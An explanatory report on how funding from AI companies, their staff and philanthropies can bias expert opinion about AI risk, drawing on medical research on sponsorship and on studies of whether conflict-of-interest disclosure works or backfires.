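# Conflict-of-interest disclosure and structural safeguards for AI risk expertise

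## How funding can bias expert opinion about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will do serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Estimates of its size vary widely, and no measurement can settle them because the worst outcomes have not happened. Legislators, journalists and company boards therefore rely on expert judgement. Some of these experts work at universities and nonprofits. Others work at frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, which develop the most capable general models, or at third-party evaluators, which test those companies' models or review their safety practices. Many of these experts get their income from AI companies, from those companies' staff and investors, or from a few philanthropies with strong views on the subject. Drug-company money has posed a similar problem in medicine for decades,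 and most of the vocabulary for discussing funding bias in AI risk comes from medicine.

### What a conflict of interest is

*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, gives the usual definition of a conflict of interest. It is a situation in which a secondary interest could unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest. The job sets the primary interest, such as the health of patients or the soundness of research. Secondary interests include income, promotion, reputation and the good of friends. For someone who assesses an AI model, the primary interest is an accurate assessment, and a salary from the company that built the model is a secondary interest.

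Having a conflict of interest is not misconduct. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, stresses that the conflict exists whether or not the interest sways anyone. If it does, the offence is called something else, such as negligence or bribery. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine in 2009, likewise describes the finding of a conflict as "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional".

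People told that they have a conflict of interest often object that money would never change their minds, or that critics should judge their work and ignore their income. Thompson answers the first objection by arguing that outsiders cannot see motives, that an inquiry thorough enough to uncover them would be intrusive, and that professionals do not always know their own. Thompson's answer to the second is that most people affected by a decision lack the competence to judge the work, and those who have it may not judge the work until the damage is done. This second answer applies especially to forecasts of catastrophe.

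Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Influence is more likely when the gain is larger, the tie is longer and closer, and the professional has more discretion. The harm is greater when the decision has wider effects and smaller when independent reviewers can check it. By these criteria, an employee of a frontier AI company who estimates the chance of disaster has a severe conflict. Company shares may make the employee rich, the estimate is mostly a matter of judgment, and no reviewer can compare it with an outcome. Yet the same employee may understand the model better than anyone outside the company. Thompson accepts that medicine must sometimes tolerate a conflict for this reason, as when the inventor of a treatment helps to design its trial. McCartney, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicts of interest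 in healthcare*, call conflicts of interest a "wicked problem" because the conflicted people's knowledge is so often valuable.

### Sway, selection and control of access

Money can distort what the public hears from experts even when no one lies. It does this in three ways, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

Sway occurs when money changes what an expert concludes or says. Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic, is married to one of its founders, and led the rewriting of its safety policy in early 2026. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. According to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, critics see this as motivated reasoning. The argument may still be right, and outsiders cannot tell whether Karnofsky would have made it without ties to the company. Suspected sway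 is usually a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't prove that the argument is biased or wrong.

Funders can bias expert opinion through selection, without changing any expert's mind, by choosing which experts and questions get funding and a hearing. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in cardiology, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that anti-arrhythmic drugs were safe and effective, and the funding helped those scientists rise to prominence. In AI, Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, a group that wants AI development halted, has accused the philanthropy Coefficient Giving of withholding grants "because they serve Anthropic's interests". If the accusation is true, people who sincerely hold one view have fewer staff and less reach than those who hold rival views. Peer review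 offers little protection because, as Thompson observes, it checks individual results better than it checks the direction of a whole field.

A company can bias expert opinion by controlling who sees its systems and data and what they may publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru after Gebru refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google called the departure a resignation. Outside researchers also depend on companies for access. Those who joined a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for the data, and had already produced several papers when it emerged that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the researchers had no way of cross-checking the data, so they could not have told a deliberate omission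 from an accidental one.

### Who pays for AI risk expertise

Company pay is the most direct source of bias, and in late 2026 much of it is in shares. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, and AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many of the company's 5,300 employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares. Many of them cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, so the wealth of Anthropic's safety researchers moves with the share price at least until then.

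Some of those shares will turn into donations. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is roughly fourteen times what Coefficient Giving, long the largest funder in AI safety, has directed to all causes since 2014. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in the company's donation-matching scheme, which added three dollars to each dollar that early employees donated. Most of the money may well go to global health and other causes far from AI, but even a small share would be large for the AI safety field. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic staff "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might review the company from outside. Anthropic's policy is that such reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Some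 evaluators turn down such donations, and others have published no rule.

Philanthropies are a third source, and the largest of them have ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna set up Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It concedes that it holds a concentrated share of philanthropic money for AI safety. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that the couple moved that stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Even so, if the nonprofit has kept the shares, the amount it can give away still depends on Anthropic's success. A foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake that Olson put at about $130 billion in October 2026, and appoints the company's board. Anthropic plans its own fund with 5 percent of its shares, though it says its AI safety research will mostly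 stay in-house.

Governments fund AI research too, through grants and their own institutes. Figures for risk research alone are hard to find, but *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) counted the funders acknowledged in papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10 percent of papers acknowledged money from industry and 51 percent acknowledged money from public or non-profit bodies. A count of acknowledgements misses an author's salary, past grants and shares. An earlier study cited in the paper looked at articles on the ethical and social implications of AI in top journals and found that 59 percent had at least one author with financial ties to big technology companies.

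The last source is easy to overlook because it involves no payment. Research on advanced models takes computing power, which the large companies own and can give away as credits. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would give at least 400 nonprofits free use of its model Claude and a $10,000 grant each. These are general charities with no special link to AI risk. A group that studies AI models would depend more on the same gift, because it would need the access to do its work and the company could withdraw it.

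Placing a nonprofit between a donor and an evaluator does not guarantee the evaluator's independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that want independent testers inside AI companies. Many of the members share funders and have staff who used to work at AI companies or at the philanthropies. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about this arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving". The comparison describes the structure fairly but fits the direction of the bias less well, because an oil-funded charity would have an obvious interest in reassuring people, whereas many donors to AI safety give because the technology frightens them.

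### Interests that pull both ways

A company that sells AI has a reason to play risk down, because alarm brings regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers. It can also gain from alarm. Strict rules may burden small rivals more than a rich company with a large safety staff, and a warning that a product could be dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs political candidates who favour AI safety regulation. The donation is consistent both with sincere fear of the technology and with hope for rules that Anthropic could meet more cheaply than its competitors.

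Gifts from company staff may favour a third position, that AI is dangerous and that careful companies can manage it. Transformer expects little of Anthropic's wealth to reach either groups such as PauseAI, which want development to stop, or groups that campaign for less regulation. Nonprofits that run safety tests or draft workable policies stand to receive far more. Even if everyone is sincere, this would leave the middle of the debate much better staffed than either end, and would mislead readers who treat the number of experts behind a view as a sign that it is true.

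A charity that exists to reduce AI risk has its own stake, since its income depends on donors who take the risk seriously. This was the complaint against a survey by AI Impacts, a research group with funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and counts AI among the gravest threats. Half of the 2,778 AI researchers who answered put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 5 percent or more. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that many questions took the existential-risk view for granted. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replies that at least one survey should ask about extinction, and points to her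 essay setting out the arguments against expecting it.

The funding is weak evidence of bias here. An organisation founded to study extreme risks would probably have asked such questions whoever paid for them, so this is more a case of funders selecting an organisation than influencing it. Who responded is a more serious worry. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers and roughly 14 percent took part. Dietterich declined because of the questions, and if others with the same doubts also declined, the sample leans towards people who find the subject worth their time.

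### What the medical evidence shows

Medicine offers the best test of whether study results favour the funder. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and four colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They expressed the differences as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference.

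| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers | Quality of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result favours the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 | Low |
| Result on harms favours the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 | Very low |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The confidence interval for harms is too wide to tell whether sponsored studies differed from independent ones. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (a ratio of 0.83). The usual signs of poor method did not explain the gap, because sponsored studies were no worse on most of them and were better at blinding (hiding from participants and staff who receives which treatment).

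The review by Lundh and colleagues cannot show that company funding caused the difference in results. It compares studies that companies chose to fund with studies that they did not, and companies may fund studies of their most promising drugs or test them against weak competitors. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless write that sponsorship "leads to" better results. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, agrees, because other funders have no reason to skew results in any consistent direction. This argument does not account for the possibility that the two groups of studies tested different things.

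A later study, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), removes much of this doubt by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. The antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials funded by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three funded by others. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Oostrom confirmed that companies test better drugs and choose weaker comparisons, so the raw gap had several causes. Most of the remaining effect arose because trials with results favorable to the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published.

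That finding matters for choosing a remedy, because much of the bias in medicine seems to come from sponsors controlling what gets published, and less of it from money changing scientists' opinions. Sismondo's account of the industry supports this, since companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most sponsored trials themselves. The size of the effect does not carry over to AI, because an opinion about AI catastrophe lacks the comparison group and agreed outcome of a drug trial. The funder's wishes are also often unclear, as the funding map shows, whereas everyone knows which result a drug trial's sponsor wants.

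### The proposed remedies and their targets

Thompson sorts medicine's responses to conflicts of interest into disclosure, management and prohibition, and notes that they usually work better in combination. The proposals for AI fall into six groups.

| Remedy | How it works | Main target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Experts tell readers or clients about their interests | Sway |
| Exclusion | People with a stake step aside from a judgement (recusal), or an organisation refuses money from interested donors | Sway |
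| Pooled and firewalled funding | Several payers fill one fund that none of them controls, and rules stop them from choosing, steering or suppressing the work | Selection, and sway |
| Neutral assignment | A body other than the company picks and pays the assessor | Selection of lenient assessors, and sway |
| Many funders | Experts whom one donor turns down can apply to another | Selection |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who disagree run a joint study and settle beforehand what result would count against each side | Sway |

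None of the six is aimed mainly at control of access. A firewall can protect the right to publish, and a neutral body could send assessors into a company if the law or a contract gave it that power. Without that power, even an expert with no conflicts and a secure income sees only what the company agrees to show.

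## The case for disclosure

Disclosure is the least demanding of the six remedies for experts, who keep their jobs, grants and shares and only have to tell readers about them. It is also the most common remedy. More than 5,400 medical journals make authors complete the same standard form (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019, *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*). Research on AI has no equivalent, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the norms for disclosing industry money in technology studies as lenient.

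### What disclosure is meant to do

The argument for disclosure starts from the fact that readers can't see much of how a study was done. As the philosopher Victor Kumar notes in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026), they can't tell from a paper, even though it describes its methods, whether the researchers dropped inconvenient data or thought of their hypothesis after seeing the results. Philosophical arguments have a similar weakness, because an author can discuss weak objections at length and address strong ones in a sentence. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends even more on its author's judgment, since the author chooses which scenarios to consider and how much weight to give each one. Readers who know who pays the author can examine those choices more closely, or wait until someone without a stake reaches the same conclusion.

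Disclosure might also change behaviour before readers see the work. John and colleagues suggest that researchers who know they will have to declare a payment may refuse it, soften their recommendations or say more about the limits of their work. The effect should be strongest for the worst arrangements, because a contract that lets a company veto publication is more embarrassing to disclose than an ordinary research grant. It may not be reliable, since in some laboratory experiments advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

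Funding statements also let others measure how funding affects research. The comparisons of company-sponsored and independent drug trials depended on these statements.

Disclosure also excludes nobody, which matters in AI because the people with the largest stakes often know the models best. Holden Karnofsky can keep arguing about safety policy from inside Anthropic, and readers can take his job and marriage into account. Disclosure also doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand which interests corrupt, which would be hard in a field where people can gain financially from either reassurance or alarm. A disclosure rule can treat a company's shareholder the same way as a charity that depends on frightened donors.

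### Whether readers use it

Most of the case for disclosure depends on readers using the information. The best-known evidence that they do is a randomized study of American doctors that Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published in 2012. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, the researchers wrote abstracts for trials of three invented drugs and varied the rigour of the trial (at three levels) and the funding statement. Some abstracts named no funder, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and some named a large drug company. NEJM Clinician reports that the company version also disclosed a financial involvement by the lead author. Of 503 specialists in internal medicine, 269 took part, and each read three abstracts.

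The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But at the same level of rigour, they found company-funded trials less credible, and they were about half as willing to prescribe the drug as when the NIH had funded the trial. This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who wrote that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

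The worry seems to me overstated in one respect only: 

it treats the rigour that a reader can see as the whole of a trial's quality. The Incidental Economist lists faults that no abstract reveals, such as withheld data, unpublished negative trials and ghostwriting. If these are more common in company-funded work, doctors are right to mark down even a trial that looks rigorous. Oostrom's finding that much of the sponsor's advantage comes from selective publication supports them, though it does not tell them whether halving their willingness to prescribe is too much or too little.

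John and colleagues tested disclosure during real peer review, in a randomized trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, a leading specialist journal. The trial ran from June 2014 to January 2018 and included 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. About half of the reviewers received an email with the authors' full conflict-of-interest statements, and the rest reviewed as usual, without them. Because most manuscripts had reviewers in both groups, the researchers could compare scores for the same paper.

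The disclosures made no detectable difference to reviewers' scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who saw them gave an average of 2.74, and those who did not gave 2.70. When a paper's authors had declared a conflict, the informed reviewers scored it slightly higher than the others did (2.96 against 2.85), but that gap could easily be chance. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points, the smallest that the journal's editors had said would change a decision. In a follow-up survey, 78 percent of the informed reviewers who responded remembered seeing the statements, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Reviewers also said that conflicts mattered and that they could correct for them.

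Many of the declared conflicts were mild, which weakens the result a little. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, 140 involved government money and only 115 involved company money. Even for those 115, the informed reviewers gave almost the same scores as the others (2.88 against 2.85), and the confidence interval rules out a drop of more than about a quarter of a point.

Evidence from economics points the other way. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed leading economists, other academic economists and a representative sample of the American public. Each person read nine short descriptions of research findings, all supposedly from good peer-reviewed papers, and rated their belief in each on a five-point scale. They then saw a randomly chosen disclosure about the author and reported how it changed their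 belief. On average, a conflict lowered trust by 28 percent. Trust fell less among economists than among the public, but the fall was still large among the most eminent economists.

The kind of conflict mattered more than the amount of money.

| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received $1 million | −44% |
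| The author's politics matched the result | −17% |
| The data were proprietary | −20% |
| The company that supplied the data kept a right to review the results | −52% |
| The company waived that right | +12% |

Trust in the author fell by only seven more points when the payment was a hundred times larger. Barrios and colleagues think this fits a belief that money biases researchers through motivated reasoning, since a researcher who was simply selling results would presumably slant them more for a million dollars. Trust fell most when a company had power over publication, which a standard list of grants and fees would leave out.

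Barrios and colleagues also estimate that readers value a conflicted paper 39 percent less than the same paper without a conflict. This figure is higher than the 28 percent because readers already suspect some papers before any disclosure, so their first rating includes part of the discount. That suspicion also lowers their ratings of papers by honest authors. Only 2 percent of the economists surveyed thought that their colleagues disclose conflicts properly, which gives readers little reason to trust a paper that declares none.

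#### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies drew attention to the conflict. Kesselheim's doctors read three abstracts in a row with different funders, and NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) records that they knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding. Barrios and colleagues also told participants that the survey was about conflicts of interest, and asked about each one directly. People in that position know that distrust is the respectable answer. A journal reviewer, by contrast, usually has one manuscript, many other things to check and no instructions for handling a conflict.

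Studies that hid their purpose from participants tend to find that disclosure has little effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners one abstract each, adapted from a real company-funded trial. Average confidence in the conclusions, out of 10, was 3.6 with no funding information, 3.8 with the funder named and 3.2 with the authors' conflicts added. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the trial was too small to settle much. The confidence interval for the fullest disclosure includes a fall of one point, or 28 percent. Schroter, Pakpoor and colleagues, in *Effect of Different Financial Competing Interest Statements on Readers' Perceptions*, found no effect on confidence among 749 British doctors who each read one educational article, though fewer than a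 tenth of the doctors invited had volunteered. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomized study of Dutch psychiatrists, also found no effect on how reliable they thought a trial was, despite their critical attitudes towards the drug industry.

The studies also differed in what they measured. John and colleagues mainly asked whether a paper deserved publication, while Kesselheim and Barrios asked about belief. A reviewer can reasonably think a conflicted paper is well made and worth publishing but still believe its conclusion less. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the reviewers also rated whether the results supported the conclusions, and disclosure did not lower those scores either.

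Evidence from another real setting falls between the extremes. Barrios and colleagues cite work by Leuz and others on a service that picks out important new research for family doctors. Disclosing an author's conflict made the service 7 to 16.5 percent less likely to include the paper. Barrios and colleagues suspect that this understates the discount, since people may hesitate to punish a powerful colleague.

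Like the French doctors, a legislator who reads one article about AI risk has a single text and no reminder to think about funding. A line naming the author's employer will probably have little effect. It should matter more if a journalist or an opposing witness brings it up, or if the legislator compares several experts. Specialists may respond least to disclosure. Barrios and colleagues found that economists discounted research with conflicts less in their own field than in other fields, so AI researchers may be slow to discount the views of colleagues who work at AI companies.

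### What payment registers changed

Public registers let people find payments without relying on a paper's footnotes. The American register, Open Payments, also makes the company that pays responsible for reporting. According to Medical Xpress, drug and device makers must report any payment or gift worth more than $10 that they give to a doctor or teaching hospital, and anyone can search the records.

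Massachusetts started its own disclosure scheme in 2009, four years before the federal one began to collect data. Marketing researchers Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda used this gap to compare doctors in Massachusetts border counties with doctors just across the state line. Prescriptions fell in Massachusetts for all three types of drug they examined, which were statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics. But the same law also restricted gifts and meals, so we can't attribute the entire decline to disclosure.

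The federal register had a much smaller effect. In a separate study, the same three researchers found that payments to doctors fell by only about 2 percent after the government put the data online. Payments rose for about one in seven doctor-drug pairs. The fall was smaller among doctors who had been receiving the most, which is the opposite of what the deterrence argument predicts. According to The Hospitalist, companies paid 826,313 American doctors a total of $12.1 billion between 2013 and 2022. The median doctor received $48, which is little to be embarrassed about. Orthopaedic surgeons as a group received $1.3 billion.

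Researchers have used the register more than doctors or patients seem to have. MDedge's *Do industry payments increase prescribing for some targeted therapies?* describes a study that matched payments to prescriptions for cancer drugs. Doctors who received meals, travel or speaking fees had about twice the odds of prescribing drugs for advanced kidney cancer, and 1.29 times the odds for a form of leukaemia. Companies may seek out doctors who already favour their products, so the payments may not have caused the prescriptions. BMJ Group (2023) reports that a later study linked payments to the prescribing of cancer drugs that guidelines do not recommend or that offer poor value, and that the researchers suggested re-examining whether companies should make personal payments to doctors at all.

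Peer reviewers of medical research receive industry money too. *Payments by Drug and Medical Device Manufacturers to US Peer Reviewers* covers 1,962 American doctors who reviewed for four major medical journals. Between 2020 and 2022, 58.9 percent of them received industry payments, and the median among those paid was about $31,000. Readers of those journals see the authors' conflicts but usually don't know who the reviewers were.

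### How many researchers comply

Most journals have no payer's register to check against, so they have to trust what authors tell them. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, tested how well this works. They collected 295 papers on social media by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They then searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, employment or papers written with company staff. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's own disclosure period, which ranged from three to five years.

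| What the audit looked for | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| An author who worked for a company | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| An industry tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| An author with a tie that the rules covered | 49% |
| An author or academic editor with such a tie | 66% |
| An author, editor or reviewer with such a tie (partly estimated) | 80% |

Fewer than half of the papers with ties disclosed them. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the rules covered. Disclosure did not clearly improve over time, and authors with long industry connections were not much more likely to disclose than those with short ones.

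The conclusion that at most one paper in five was independent of industry throughout is based on the last row. Reviewers are normally anonymous, so the researchers looked at 82 who had agreed to be named and found that about 30 percent had recent ties. They assumed that each remaining paper had two reviewers who were about as likely to have ties, but people who sign their reviews may not be typical. Without the reviewer estimate, the independent share is about one in three.

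The audit also sets a demanding standard for "independent." A paper fails if one author has previously written a paper with a Google employee, even if the new paper is about Facebook, and joint papers were the most common kind of tie. The audit measures connections, which don't prove influence, but it also misses many of them. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had shown only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

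The undisclosed ties may affect the direction of the field. Industry-connected papers were more common in research on why people share misinformation, which tends to focus on users, and less common in research on how the platforms themselves work. Industry-connected papers also received about twice as much attention as others. The audit can't show that money caused either pattern, but a reader who trusted the declarations would not have known about either.

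In economics, Barrios and colleagues want journals to punish authors who hide conflicts. In an article for ProMarket, they add two rules about data. Journals should publish the terms on which authors obtained private data, and should reject papers if the supplier kept a right to approve the results beyond what confidentiality requires. The second rule goes beyond disclosure by limiting what can be given in return for money or access. It follows from their finding that readers distrust research most when the data supplier can approve the results.

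### FrontierMath

AI has its own example of late disclosure. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of them, while earlier models had solved under 2 percent. OpenAI had supported the work on FrontierMath, but Epoch added this to its paper only after the announcement.

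In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted a mistake. The contract had stopped Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch held back a set. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the material it could access.

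None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 percent, but both the version and the test conditions differed from OpenAI's. Still, people judged the result in December without facts they needed. The most useful fact was who could see the answers, and a statement disclosing only that OpenAI had funded the benchmark would not have told them that. The mathematicians also lost the chance to decide whether they wanted to work on an OpenAI project, a loss that none of the reader trials measures.

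For a third-party evaluator, the equivalent disclosure would cover who paid, what the company let the evaluator see, and whether the company could review, delay or block the report. Readers could then tell whether the company had the power to suppress the result, although the evaluator would not gain any more access.

### The philosophers' open letter

In the summer of 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, asked philosophy journals to adopt disclosure rules. AI companies now hire and fund philosophers, and O'Connor told *Science* that links between industry and philosophy had grown greatly in five years (UC Irvine, *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures*, 2026). O'Connor and Callender's *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* says that philosophy has almost no norms on the subject and calls disclosure an "easy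 first step". About 170 people had signed by then. O'Connor also co-wrote the social media audit, so she has an intellectual stake in the idea that industry distorts research.

Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* reproduces the letter's list of interests to disclose, which includes jobs, consulting, grants and investments, as well as unpaid collaboration, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with company employees. The letter also calls for disclosures on papers that journals have already published.

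Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry, accepts the basic rule but thinks that including personal relationships makes it too broad. This objection is reasonable for friends and former colleagues but weaker for spouses, since marriage to a company's founder can involve far more money than any research grant. Limiting the disclosure of relationships to partners and close family would cover the serious cases without requiring philosophers to list their friends.

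Kumar also objects that retroactive disclosure applies a norm that did not exist when the authors submitted their work, and that a failure to disclose may deserve a correction but not a retraction. Adding a dated note to an old paper seems harmless, because it informs readers without accusing the author of breaking a rule, but a retraction would punish the author for an omission that was allowed at the time. Old ties can also be hard to reconstruct. In the comments on O'Connor and Callender's article, the philosopher Patrick Lin doubts that anyone could work out who sponsored 20 years of conference trips, and worries that critics could use such lists against people. Callender replies that drug companies once used lavish trips to win over doctors, and that each field has to keep adjusting what it asks people to disclose.

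A broader complaint is that the letter focuses on the wrong sources of bias. Kumar argues that most philosophical writing on AI is already hostile to it, that journals reward criticism, and that foundations steer research as much as companies do. Callender replies that even a small share of biased work can do damage, as it did with tobacco and climate change. Both points can be true, and together they favour a disclosure rule that covers every funder. In AI risk, that would mean declaring a grant from Coefficient Giving as well as a consulting fee from OpenAI.

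Kumar's remaining fear is that some signatories may next want to bar industry-funded authors altogether, since disclosure is too weak a response if AI companies really resemble tobacco companies. Callender says the letter asks for transparency, not "disassociation", though he thinks disassociation was right for tobacco.

Lin also asked whether the rules should cover editors and reviewers. The audit gives a good reason to include them. About a third of the papers with academic editors had an editor with a recent industry tie, and none of those papers disclosed it. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, suggested a standing register where each researcher lists interests once and refers readers to it, which would reduce paperwork and show how ties change over time. A further improvement would be a rule modelled on Open Payments that requires AI companies and foundations to publish what they give to outside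 experts, including shares, computing credits and access to models. Journals and journalists could then check the experts' declarations against the payers' records.

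## The case that disclosure can backfire

A trial that gives people the same text with and without a funding statement can test whether the statement changes readers' opinions, but not whether authors write differently when they know readers will see their conflicts. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) told advisers whether a client would know about their conflict of interest, then let them decide what to tell the client. The advisers gave worse advice when the client knew, and clients did not fully correct for it. Much of the later research on disclosure extends or disputes this experiment.

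### The coin-jar experiment

Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment, which involved 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, 67 as advisers and 80 as clients. Their task was to judge the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06 and averaged $18.16. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Each client then received one adviser's suggestion at random, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made an estimate.

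Clients earned $5 if their estimate was within 50 cents of the true value. The payment fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, so an estimate more than $5 off earned nothing. In one group, advisers also earned more when their client was accurate, and clients knew this. In the other two groups, advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the client's estimate rose above the true value, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 too high. Clients in one of these groups were not told about the conflict. Clients in the other saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion, explaining how the adviser earned money.

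Advisers also recorded a private estimate of each jar and earned a small bonus if it was accurate. This let the researchers compare what advisers believed with what they told clients.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
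| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure barely changed conflicted advisers' private estimates, but it more than doubled the amount by which their suggestions exceeded those estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10.

Clients became more suspicious with disclosure. Their average estimate was $3.35 below the average suggestion without disclosure and $6.02 below it with disclosure, a difference of $2.67. But advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the average estimate ended up $1.33 higher.

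The higher average, $18.14, was almost exactly the true average of the jars, so it did not cost clients money. Their pay depended on their error on each jar, and errors in opposite directions cancel out only in the average. If two clients both guess $16 for an $18 jar, each is off by $2 and earns $3.50. If one guesses $12 and the other $24, their average is exactly right, but both earn nothing.

Cain expected disclosure to scatter estimates in this way, because clients who distrust their adviser rely on their own poor view of the jar, and some distrust the adviser more than others. Estimates were more spread out with disclosure, though that difference could be chance. The average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69, a statistically significant increase. Clients' pay fell by 34 cents a jar, or about a fifth.

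The jars were an awkward choice for this test because people tend to undervalue them. Even advisers with no conflict guessed about $2.50 too low on average, so a little exaggeration could make advice more accurate, and a client who discounted it could end up further from the truth. The fall in clients' pay also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cain therefore recalculated the payments as if each jar were worth what advisers without a conflict had estimated. On that basis, disclosure cut clients' pay from $1.89 to $1.42, a statistically significant drop.

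### House prices and a replication

A second experiment avoided this problem by using houses, which people could value more accurately. It became the main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers, but not clients, saw the houses' tax valuations and the prices of similar homes. Each client kept the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand.

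With disclosure, conflicted advisers raised their average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000, for houses that had sold for an average of $190,000. Clients discounted the advice by about $26,000 instead of $11,000, but this was still too little. Clients' pay fell from $1.37 to 87 cents a house, a statistically significant drop this time.

FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one replication of this research, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and counts it as successful. Sah also found that conflicted advisers exaggerated more with disclosure. Like the original researchers, she found little or no sign that clients made higher or less accurate estimates, but clients did earn less with disclosure when she combined the data from the two studies. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the harm to clients.

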